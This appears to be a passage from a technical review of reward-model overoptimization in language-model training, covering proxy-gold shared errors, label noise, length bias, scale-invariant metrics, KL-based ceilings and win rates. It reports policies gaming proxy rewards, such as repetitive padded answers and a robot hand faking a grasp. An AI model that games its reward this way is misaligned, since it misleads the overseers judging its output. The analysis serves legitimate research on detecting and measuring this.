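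Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds of training show how much coverage matters. In one variant, they trained each round's proxy on only 1,000 new comparisons between responses from the latest policy, and restarted the policy from the same initial model. The proxy's size and the number of labels stayed the same from round to round. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence, but by the fourth it no longer did. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, but it also gave the proxy four times as much data.

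### Shared errors

If a proxy and a gold model share errors, optimizing the proxy raises the gold score without improving the responses. Shared pretraining is one likely source of such errors. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) took the gold model, proxy and policy from one family of open models, OPT. The gold model had 6.7 billion parameters and the other two had 1.3 billion each. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-3 models for all three. Aouad and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the proxies and policy, but a Llama model as the gold model.

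A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Write *q* for a response's true quality, *s* for an error that the proxy and the gold model share, and *e* for an error that only the proxy makes:

$$\text{proxy}=q+s+e,\qquad \text{gold}=q+s.$$

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Selecting for high proxy scores raises each part in proportion to its variance. If the proxy score rises by 4 points, *q* rises by 2, *s* by 1 and *e* by 1. The gold score rises by 3, and a third of that gain is error. If the gold model came from an unrelated family and its errors were independent of the proxy's, its score would rise by only 2 on the same responses.

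No curve falls in this example, because normally distributed errors don't produce a decline. But if quality starts to fall while the shared error keeps growing, the gold score peaks later than quality does, or never peaks. Shared pretraining should therefore make a proxy look more robust than it is. Researchers who have saved their policies' responses could measure the effect without further training by rescoring those responses with a gold model from another family.

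Overlapping data can have a similar effect. If a gold model relabels pairs from its own training data, some of those labels may repeat choices it memorized, while its scores for the optimized policy's new responses can only come from generalization. The gold model's standard may then differ slightly between the proxy's training labels and the test scores.

### Two kinds of label noise

Human labels are less consistent than a gold model's, so Coste and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels in many of their experiments. Without those flips, they saw almost no overoptimization in best-of-*n*. They note that this agrees with AlpacaFarm's label-noise experiments.

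Coste and colleagues chose 25% because human labellers often disagree about 25% of the time. But the rate at which two people disagree is higher than the rate at which each of them errs. If two labellers independently choose the worse response with probability *f*, they agree with probability

$$(1-f)^2+f^2.$$

If two labellers make errors independently, each 25% of the time, they agree 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for human labellers. An error rate of 15%, which Dai and colleagues used in one experiment, gives 74.5% agreement, near the top. On this simple model, 25% noise represents an unusually inconsistent group of labellers.

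Aouad and colleagues' labels, sampled with Bradley–Terry probabilities, had a higher error rate of 33.6%, but the errors were mostly on pairs with similar gold scores, whereas uniform flipping is equally likely to change the label of any pair. The next table compares the two methods at different gaps in gold score. The "cost" is the average gold reward lost by always trusting the label, which is the error rate multiplied by the gap.

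| Gap in gold score | Errors, uniform 25% noise | Errors, sampled labels | Cost, uniform noise | Cost, sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 45.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 25% | 26.9% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 25% | 11.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.8% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.2% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

Uniform noise flips a quarter of the labels, even when one response is good and the other is terrible, so the average loss from wrong labels grows without limit as the gap between the two responses widens. With sampled labels, that loss never exceeds 0.28 points, whatever the gap.

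The kind of noise also affects what a proxy can learn from unlimited data. Sampled labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so with enough of them the best-fitting proxy recovers the gold model's score gaps. Uniformly flipped labels don't fit the formula. Suppose the gold model ranks A above B and B above C. With 25% of labels flipped, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C each 75% of the time. The first two rates are odds of 3 to 1, which multiply under the formula to 9 to 1, or 90%, for A against C. No set of scores can therefore match all three rates. The training loss is also much larger when the proxy confidently disagrees with a label. If the proxy scores a good response 4 points above a terrible one, the loss is 0.02 when the label is correct and 4.02 when it is flipped. Training therefore pulls the scores of good and terrible responses closer together.

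Uniform noise may bring overoptimization into view by making terrible responses with very high proxy scores more common. Gao and colleagues prove that if gold scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. A fall requires worse errors, such as very high proxy scores for a few terrible responses. Suppose that with clean labels, one response in 100,000 is both terrible and scored this highly. A set of 12,500 draws then has only a 12% chance of containing at least one. If noisy labels raise the share to one in 1,000, nearly every set contains one, and best-of-*n* will select it. Coste and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why the decline appears within their range of *n* only when the labels are noisy.

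Aouad and colleagues found that noise made less difference, but they measured how the highest gold gain grows with the number of comparisons. For best-of-*n* with the smallest proxy, their formula for this growth accounted for 95.1% of the variance with sampled labels and 99.2% with clean ones. In their theory, sampled noise affects only a constant in the formula, and that constant depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of gold scores. They suggest that more comparisons would average the noise out. That is plausible for sampled labels, but the result is little evidence about uniform flips, and it doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues' finding about whether a decline appears.

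Human labelling probably contains both kinds of random error. People disagree more about close calls, as sampled labels do, and they sometimes misread an instruction or click the wrong button, which can happen on any pair. They can also make the same mistake consistently, for example by choosing a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Neither kind of random noise reproduces consistent mistakes, and more labels would only make the proxy learn them more precisely.

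### Matching prompts and responses

Test prompts that resemble the training prompts make a proxy look more reliable. Aouad and colleagues tested on 128 held-out prompts, but these came from the same source as the training prompts and had nearly the same mix of topics. Coding made up 32.5% of the training prompts and 33.6% of the test prompts. Wolf and colleagues used separate parts of AlpacaFarm for training the proxy, optimizing the policy and evaluating it, so their prompts were new but similar in kind.

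A developer might train a proxy on general questions and then optimize a policy on medical ones. Dai and colleagues point out that the proxy may be unable to score any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. The gold curve could then fall from the start. KL divergence doesn't detect this, because it measures how much the policy's responses to a prompt have changed, not how unusual the prompt is.

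The source of the proxy's training responses also matters. Gao, Coste, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues all trained their first proxies on responses from the starting policy, so at zero nats the policy produces the kind of responses the proxy was trained on. Dai and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset and then optimized Alpaca-7B, so the policy's responses may have differed from their proxies' training data from the start. At the same number of nats from the starting policy, the two kinds of proxy could therefore differ considerably in reliability.

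Dai and colleagues repeated their experiment with AlpacaFarm data. Both ordinary PPO and worst-case optimization over an ensemble overoptimized earlier than in the original experiment, which they attribute to having 20,000 comparisons instead of 30,000. But they also trained a new gold model, on UltraFeedback combined with AlpacaFarm comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The earlier overoptimization could come from the smaller dataset, the different prompts or the new gold model.

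### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Synthetic gold scores allow experiments too large to run with human labellers. Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million responses to their test prompts. Wolf and colleagues used 40,000 gold scores for the regular evaluations in a 6,000-step run, and they repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

A gold model is also repeatable: it gives a response the same score next year as today, whereas a new group of labellers might have different standards, so researchers can change one condition and keep the rest fixed. Coste and colleagues could compare clean and noisy labels because they knew the gold model's ranking of every pair, but with human data they would have had no clean labels.

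Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimization with human judges in 2020, so the evidence that it happens doesn't depend on gold models. Experiments with gold models are most useful for studying how overoptimization varies with the proxy, the data and the optimizer. They are weaker evidence about how far a developer can safely optimize a real policy, because the answer depends on how closely the gold model matches people's judgments.

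The experiments leave out two gaps. A gold model can differ from the labels people would give, and those labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues illustrate the second gap with a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. A gold model that predicted the labellers' choices perfectly would have given this behaviour a high score.

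The first gap is probably widest where the gold curve falls. A gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons. Dai and colleagues' proxy became much less accurate on responses containing tokens unusual in its training data, and a gold model may also agree less with people on responses unlike those it was trained on, though a larger model would probably lose less accuracy. Testing on ordinary validation pairs can't detect this problem, because heavily optimized responses don't look like ordinary ones. The gold model might score unusual but good responses too low, producing a decline that people wouldn't see, or score bad responses too high, hiding a decline that people would see.

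Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on UltraFeedback's original labels and used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare the policy's checkpoints. The policy's win rate against its starting point fell from 50.8% after 79 PPO steps to 46.8% after 158, a drop they call severe.

The numbers don't support such a strong description. Most of the win rates they report are multiples of 1/252, which suggests a test set of 252 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so neither result is distinguishable from a tie. Their own training method, which discourages tokens that are rare in the proxy's training data, had a much clearer result, beating the starting point with a win rate of 61.5% after 158 steps. The test is also limited as evidence about human preferences, because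 the proxy learned from UltraFeedback's labels, which GPT-4 supplied, and a closely related OpenAI model judged the results.

Researchers could check a synthetic curve against human judgment without measuring all of it. People would compare responses from the reported peak with responses from the start, and responses from the end with responses from the peak. Together, the two comparisons would require about 800 human judgments for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, or about 4,800 for a margin of 2 points. If people also preferred the peak to the end, then quality declined by their judgment too, even if they liked responses from some other point on the curve best.

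### Length bias in the gold measure

A bias toward longer answers is the most familiar error that a proxy and a gold measure can share. Human labellers often prefer longer, more detailed answers, and reward models trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. Language models used as judges can have the same bias. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic judge, has had a length-controlled version since 2024 to correct for it.

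In the following invented example, a policy's answers get longer throughout training, while their quality, ignoring length, peaks at the third checkpoint. The last two columns show gold measures that add a bonus for every 100 words beyond the initial 150.

| Checkpoint | Average words | Quality apart from length | Gold score, bonus of 0.2 | Gold score, bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
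| 2 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 300 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.30 |

With the smaller bonus, the peak stays at the third checkpoint but the decline shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10. With the larger one, the decline disappears, as it does for any bonus above about 0.27 points per 100 words. A falling curve from a measure that favours length is therefore still good evidence of overoptimization if the answers were getting longer, but a rising curve from the same measure is much weaker evidence of improvement.

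The gold models in these studies don't simply reward length. Coste and colleagues' single-proxy policies produced repetitive answers that scored well on the proxy and poorly on the gold model. One of these answers, an explanation of cloud computing, calls the cloud "the future of technology" several times. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO's responses grew to nearly the maximum length, and the gold score fell. But a gold model could score extreme repetition low and still give too much credit for moderate padding, which would shift the peak in the gold score to the right without removing it.

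Coste and colleagues stopped answers at 256 tokens, and the cloud computing answer breaks off mid-sentence. Some of the fall in gold score may be a penalty for unfinished answers. With a higher limit, the same policy might finish more answers and its gold score might peak later, or it might fill the extra space with more repetition.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explains their results by adding a length correction to the training objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the model's win rates at different KL divergences, but the model still overoptimized, and the correction may have made the problem worse. Length was therefore not the only thing the policy exploited.

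They also fitted a straight line relating each response's log-ratio, which serves as the proxy reward in methods like DPO, to its length. Length explained more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Fitting the same kind of line to gold scores on the reference policy's responses would give a first estimate of the bonus per 100 words. Some of that slope would be legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. To isolate the bias, a study could score each answer with and without added padding and measure how much the padding raises the gold score.

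## Quantities that survive a change of scale

Some quantities are the same whatever unit and zero point researchers choose for gold reward. Five of them describe most of an overoptimization curve: the KL divergence, with its estimator and margin of error; the standardized gold gain; the win rate against the reference policy; the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks; and the drop in gold reward from the peak to the end of the run, in standard deviations. No calculation can remove differences in which responses two gold models score as good.

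### Four ways to change the gold scores

Suppose researchers finish optimizing, save all the responses, and then change the gold scores. They could add the same constant to every score, multiply every score by a positive number, add a different constant for each prompt, or apply a strictly increasing function such as the log-sigmoid. The responses stay the same, so any quantity that changes depends partly on the scale of the scores.

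| Quantity | Constant shift | Positive rescaling | Per-prompt shift | Any increasing transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage improvement in gold score | No | Yes | No | No |
| Raw gold gain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gold gain ÷ pooled standard deviation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gold gain ÷ standard deviation within prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss from peak to end ÷ standard deviation within prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
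| KL divergence at the gold peak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Win rate against the reference policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL divergence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that all the policies answer the same prompts, so per-prompt constants cancel. Changes to the gold scores don't affect KL divergence, because it is calculated without them.

The last column matters even to researchers who never transform their scores. When a gold model labels pairs of responses without noise, the labels depend only on which response scores higher, so any increasing transform of the gold model would have produced the same labels, the same proxy and the same policy. The choice of scale has an effect only when the researchers average the gold scores for the final plot, where it can change the position of the peak.

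### How much gold reward a given KL can buy

Dividing by a standard deviation removes the unit but does not account for how far the policy moved. To account for that, researchers need to know how large a gain was possible. If gold reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, the earlier limit of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations on proxy gain at *K* nats also applies to gold gain. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof, shown here for a single prompt.

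For any function *f* of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

The right side minus the left is the KL divergence from π to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with *f* in place of *r*/λ, and a KL divergence is never negative. Now let *R* be the gold reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, and choose $f=t(R-\mu)$ for some positive number *t*. For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Writing Δ for the gold gain and dividing by *t* gives

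$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every *t*. The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\;\le\;\sqrt{2K}.$$

A policy can gain at most 2 standard deviations at 2 nats of KL and 4 at 8 nats. The argument assumes nothing about the proxy or the training algorithm, so the ceiling applies to both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. Mroueh (2024) likewise argues in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a better algorithm can't change how the ceiling grows with KL, because that depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy.

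The argument extends to many prompts, and doing so settles which standard deviation to use. Let prompt *x* have standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and divergence $K_x$. The average gain is at most the average of $\sigma_x\sqrt{2K_x}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\operatorname{avg}\!\left(\sigma_x\sqrt{2K_x}\right)\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(\sigma_x^2)}\;\sqrt{2\operatorname{avg}(K_x)}.$$

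The first factor on the right is the square root of the average within-prompt variance. If researchers divide by it, the ceiling still holds with the average KL divergence. A pooled standard deviation is larger, so the ceiling would hold for it too, but the margin would depend on arbitrary constants that differ between prompts.

The gold gain as a share of its ceiling has no units:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\Delta/\sigma}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

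None of the studies discussed so far reports this ratio, which is proposed here. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal. For best-of-*n* with a perfect proxy, the efficiency is then 0.91 at *n* = 2 and 0.94 at *n* = 1,000, so it hardly changes with *n*. With an imperfect proxy, it is multiplied by the correlation between the two rewards, so a correlation of 0.7 gives about 0.64 at *n* = 2 and 0.66 at *n* = 1,000. If the measured efficiency falls as *n* grows, the results have departed from this model, and this can happen while the gold reward is still rising.

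The ratio depends on an accurate KL divergence. Reading 16 nats as 144 would cut the ratio to a third of its correct value. Using the best-of-*n* formula where responses often repeat overstates the divergence and makes the proxy look worse than it is. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If log-ratios are normally distributed, their standard deviation at 16 nats is about 5.7, so 1,000 responses give a standard error of 0.18 nats. Reinforcement learning often increases KL through changes that affect neither reward, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a poor proxy, and the ratio is best used to compare results within one method.

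A policy that moves unevenly across prompts also scores low. If it moves 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, it averages 5 nats, which gives a nominal ceiling of 3.16 standard deviations. But if the prompts have equal spread, it can gain at most 1.0 on average.

### When the ceiling is wrong

The ceiling assumes a normal distribution and changes a lot under other distributions. Each row below uses best-of-1,000 selection with a perfect proxy, so the formula gives 5.91 nats and a ceiling of 3.44.

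| Gold reward under the reference policy | Gain in standard deviations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.24 | 0.94 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, with a long tail of very good responses | 6.49 | 1.89 |
| Exponential, with a long tail of very bad responses | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The ratio ranges from 0.29 to 1.89 even though all four proxies are flawless. A value above 1 is obviously wrong, but the low values are more dangerous because a reader would blame the proxy for them. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined had longer tails on the low side, so efficiencies in a set-up like theirs would probably understate the proxy's quality.

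Mroueh's version of the ceiling covers any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, which means that the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ never exceeds $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The σ in that condition can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a program scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and the reference policy is right 1% of the time. A policy that is always right is 4.6 nats from the reference and gains 0.99 in average reward. That gain is 9.95 standard deviations, more than three times $\sqrt{2K}$. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a ceiling of $R_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 1.52 here, above the gain of 0.99. This ceiling requires a known range, however, and Mroueh points out that most reward models have none, since their last layer can output any number.

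A more robust option is to measure the ceiling. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, optimize one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward with the same settings, and report

$$\text{normalised drop ratio}=\frac{\text{gold gain from optimizing the proxy}}{\text{gold gain from optimizing the gold reward}}.$$

A higher value is better, despite the name. It equals 1 in all four rows of the table, as it should for a perfect proxy, and like the standardized gain, it is unaffected by the three changes of scale. For best-of-*n*, it takes almost no extra work if researchers have gold scores for the whole pool, because they can sort by those instead of by the proxy. For reinforcement learning, it requires a second training run, and the two runs may end at different KL divergences. It is rarely affordable when human judges provide the gold measure.

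Too little data can also limit the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove a second ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where *M* is the number of training comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With *M* = 600 and *p* = 0.01, the logarithm is 2.56, so at 8 nats the efficiency can't exceed 0.57 whatever the optimizer does. Their theory assumes each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to such responses, so the second ceiling is more useful for explaining why gains level off than for calculating a limit.

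### One comparison worked through

Suppose Study A used best-of-405 and Study B used best-of-19, each with its own gold model, and neither had many repeated responses.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gold gain | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation within prompts | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5 | 2 |
| Standardized gold gain | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ceiling, $\sqrt{2K}$ | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| Efficiency | 0.47 | 0.50 |

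Study B's raw gain is two and a half times Study A's, but measured in standard deviations, Study A's gain is one and a half times Study B's. Their efficiencies are nearly equal. If the rewards are jointly normal, the correlation between proxy and gold rewards is about 0.51 in one study and 0.54 in the other. The two proxies are probably about equally good, and Study A searched harder.

Study B's small lead in the last row is not meaningful. If repeated responses had lowered Study A's true divergence to 4 nats, Study A's efficiency would be 0.53 and the order would reverse.

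One standard deviation doesn't represent the same amount of quality in both studies, because it depends on how varied the reference policy's responses are. Suppose Study B's researchers had sampled at a lower temperature, which halved the spread to 1.5 and reduced the raw gain to 2.0. The standardized gain would rise from 1.0 to 1.33 although the responses had improved less. A standardized gain measures how far a policy moved relative to the spread of its reference policy's scores. To find out which study's policy gave better answers, a common gold model would have to score both sets of responses.

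### Locating the peak and measuring the fall

The KL divergence at the gold peak is measured in nats, which don't depend on the reward scale, but it is hard to locate because curves are flat near the top. Suppose a gold curve, plotted against the square root of KL, is a parabola that starts at zero and peaks at 1.5 standard deviations and 9 nats. The curve is within 0.05 standard deviations of its maximum from 6.0 to 12.6 nats, so an error of that size in the gold scores could put the observed peak anywhere in this range. Two studies that report peaks at 7 and 12 nats may therefore have the same underlying peak. Reporting the range of KL over which the curve is indistinguishable from its highest point is more informative than reporting a single value. A run that never turns down should count as "no peak up to" its last KL value, not as a peak at that value.

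The measured loss from peak to end is biased upward as well as noisy, because researchers choose the highest of several noisy measurements as the peak. If a run has 20 checkpoints with independent errors of 0.05 standard deviations, and its true gold curve is flat, the highest measurement will on average be about 0.09 above the true level, and the study will report a loss of about that size where none occurred. The bias is smaller for best-of-*n* curves, because all the points come from one pool of responses and their errors are correlated.

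Researchers can remove the problem by splitting the prompts, using one half to pick the peak and the other to measure the gold reward there and at the end. Aouad and colleagues picked the best *n* and measured its gain on the same 128 prompts, so their highest gains are probably slightly too high. In *Whether or Where?*, a study of when best-of-*n* starts to do harm, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) chose a limit on *n* with one half of the prompts and tested it on the other.

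### What a win rate leaves out

With a perfect proxy and no ties, best-of-*n* beats a single reference response with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). The *n* candidates and the reference response are *n* + 1 draws from the same policy, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-*n* loses only if the reference response is the best. Beirami and colleagues prove that *n*/(*n* + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate for a real language model, and that the true win rate is close to this bound when responses rarely repeat.

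| *n* | KL by formula | Win rate, perfect proxy | Standardized gain, normal gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

Between *n* = 100 and *n* = 1,000, the gold reward rises by another 0.73 standard deviations, but the win rate rises by less than one percentage point, which on 300 prompts is the difference between three losses and none. A win-rate curve can therefore look flat while the policy is still improving a lot, or while it is getting worse but most of its responses still score above the reference policy's.

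Ties lower the maximum win rate by an amount that depends on how researchers count them. For the model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-*n* approaches tying with half of the reference responses as *n* grows, so the win rate approaches 75% if a tie counts as half a win and 50% if it counts as no win.

The choice of opponent affects win rates more than its brief mention in most papers suggests. Suppose one policy always produces responses of quality 1, while another produces 0 half the time and 3 the other half. Against an opponent that always scores 0.5, the first policy wins 100% of the time and the second 50%. Against an opponent that always scores 2, the first never wins and the second still wins 50%. So changing the opponent can reverse a ranking. Dai and colleagues' test compares the policy with its own starting point, so the win rate has to start at 50%. Rafailov and colleagues'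 study compares it with summaries from the dataset, so the win rate can start elsewhere. No formula converts one win rate into the other.

A win rate also hides the severe failures that overoptimization tends to produce. If optimization makes 90% of responses better by 0.2 standard deviations of gold reward and 10% worse by 5, the policy beats its starting point on 90% of prompts even though its average gold reward falls by 0.32 standard deviations. Reporting the average margin on the lost prompts would reveal this, but would again require a unit of reward.

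### Distances between reward functions

Some measures, such as the EPIC and STARC distances from research on reward learning, compare the proxy with the gold reward directly, without measuring how well the policy does. Wen and colleagues cite them as bounding how much a policy that is optimal for one reward can lose on another. Both distances put each reward function into a standard form before comparing them, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. For a model that answers single prompts, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's mean score and dividing by the overall spread, which removes rescaling and both constant and per-prompt shifts.

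The distance still depends on which responses are used to measure it. Suppose a proxy equals the gold reward except on one response in 100,000. That response's gold reward is 4 standard deviations below average, and the proxy scores it 10 standard deviations too high. Over the reference policy's responses, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9995, so any distance based on it is almost zero. Best-of-100,000 sampling would draw at least one such response on 63% of prompts, and would then usually select it. Measuring the distance on the optimized policy's responses would reveal the flaw, but the result would depend on the particular optimization run as much as on the proxy.

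The maximum mean discrepancy that Wolf and colleagues use is unaffected by constant shifts and positive rescaling, but per-prompt shifts can alter it because they change the shape of the distribution over all prompts. It also depends on the width of the function used to measure how close scores are, so two studies would have to use the same width before comparing values. In Wolf and colleagues' study, it rose at high KL divergence even in later rounds, when the average proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, so it showed a difference that the averages missed. Because it doesn't match scores response by response, it is more useful as a warning within one study than as a number to compare across studies.

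### Chi-squared divergence

The weak point of the $\sqrt{2K}$ ceiling is its dependence on the tails. Chi-squared divergence avoids it:

$$\chi^2(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1.$$

The standardized gain in any reward with finite variance is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the policy that went from 1% right to always right, χ² is 99, and the gain equals the bound of 9.95. For other rewards the bound can be very loose. Mroueh gives a limit of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ on χ² for best-of-*n*, which is 499 at *n* = 1,000. Its square root is 22.3, while a normally distributed gold reward gains only 3.24.

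Laidlaw and colleagues, whose 2025 work on correlated proxies Aouad and colleagues cite, favour this divergence for limiting reward hacking. The attraction is that it turns a correlation into a guarantee. Let the proxy and gold rewards have correlation ρ under the reference policy, each in its own standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Since optimization can raise the error by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$,

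$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.7 and a normally distributed proxy, this inequality guarantees a positive gold gain up to best-of-11, or 1.5 nats of KL divergence, for any error distribution. KL divergence alone gives no such guarantee without an assumption about the errors' tails. But 1.5 nats is a small fraction of the range most studies cover, and beyond it the inequality doesn't determine whether there is a decline.

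In reinforcement learning runs, researchers have to estimate χ² from samples by averaging the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 16 nats, the true average is about 8 × 10¹³, and nearly all of it comes from responses too rare to appear in any sample. Chi-squared divergence is therefore practical only for best-of-*n*, where the formula gives it, and for policies that training has barely changed.

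### Tail calibration

Best-of-*n* depends heavily on the responses that the proxy scores highest. At *n* = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues therefore check the proxy there. They rank each prompt's responses by proxy score and estimate *Q*(*u*), the average true quality of responses at percentile *u*. The average quality of best-of-*n* is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

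They prove that *V* can't have more turning points than *Q*. Best-of-*n* can only get worse with larger *n* if, somewhere in the ranking, responses with higher proxy scores are worse on average. Their summary statistic is the average of *Q* over the top of the ranking minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the responses with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than a random response. The statistic depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so any increasing transform of the proxy leaves the statistic unchanged. When the gold measure is whether an answer is correct, the statistic is a difference in accuracy, so its unit needs no interpretation.

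Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five benchmarks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a single coding benchmark, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than average. For one of those six reward models, accuracy followed the usual rise and fall, peaking at *n* = 2 and then dropping 5.9 percentage points by *n* = 32. For three others, accuracy fell from the first extra draw, so the KL divergence at their gold peak is zero.

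The tail statistic scored 0.983 at predicting where a limit on *n* would help, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proxy's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, and the difference is within the margin of error. Only nine of the 130 cases were positive, so the test could hardly have separated the two predictors. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail statistic shows which values of *n* are at risk, but it needs responses with known true quality and covers only best-of-*n*. It also can't detect flaws too rare to show up in the pool, and these can matter when *n* is large. For example, a flaw in the top ten-thousandth of the ranking has almost no effect on 32 draws but a large effect on 10,000.

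### Reward-model accuracy

The figure developers most often publish for a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy stays the same under all four changes of scale, and researchers can measure it without optimizing anything. How well accuracy predicts the result of optimization depends on the method.

Accuracy predicts best-of-*n* results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores, which mostly measure accuracy, and their best-of-16 results on other tasks. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. These figures may be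 lower partly because ten versions of one model differ less than 113 models from many developers, and a narrow range of quality weakens any correlation.

Reward models' benchmark scores are less closely related to policy quality in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. When the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, the policy was much worse than expected from the reward model's score.

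In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) squeezed the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so the result was still 100% accurate. A policy trained on it gained gold reward more slowly than policies trained on proxies that correctly ordered only about two-thirds of the policy's own response pairs. When probable responses all have nearly the same reward, the training gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy as well as accuracy. Since this variance depends on the unit of the scores, they first put their reward models on a common scale. Across a handful of reward models, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the data, and an average of variance and accuracy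 correlated at 0.94.

Even for best-of-*n*, accuracy is a poor predictor of whether gold reward will eventually fall. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, accuracy on random pairs is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, or 75% at ρ = 0.7. Accuracy then determines the whole gold curve, but the curve never falls. Declines come from errors at the top of the ranking, which make up a tiny share of the pairs. Wen and colleagues found that gold reward hardly declined for any proxy under one gold model but declined for nearly all of them under another, although many of the pairings of proxy and gold model had similar accuracy.

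### A checklist for curves

Readers can compare an overoptimization curve with others if the study reports:

- the KL divergence in nats per response, with its direction, reference policy, estimator, sampling settings and standard error;
- the raw gold gain, and the standard deviation of gold reward within prompts under the reference policy;
- the win rate against the reference policy, the rule for ties, and the average margin on lost prompts;
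- the range of KL divergence in which the peak could lie, or the largest value reached if gold reward never fell;
- the loss from peak to end, measured on prompts that played no part in choosing the peak;
- for best-of-*n*, the gain from selecting by gold score at the same *n*;
- the proxy and gold scores of individual responses, labelled by prompt and checkpoint.

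## Which findings have been reproduced

Nearly all successful reproductions of overoptimization results so far have been qualitative. Later studies have found the same rise and fall, or the same direction of effect, with other models and data. They have rarely reproduced the same equation, coefficients or peak, because few papers report the units and settings needed to compare them.

| Finding | Original study | Verdict |
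|---|---|---|
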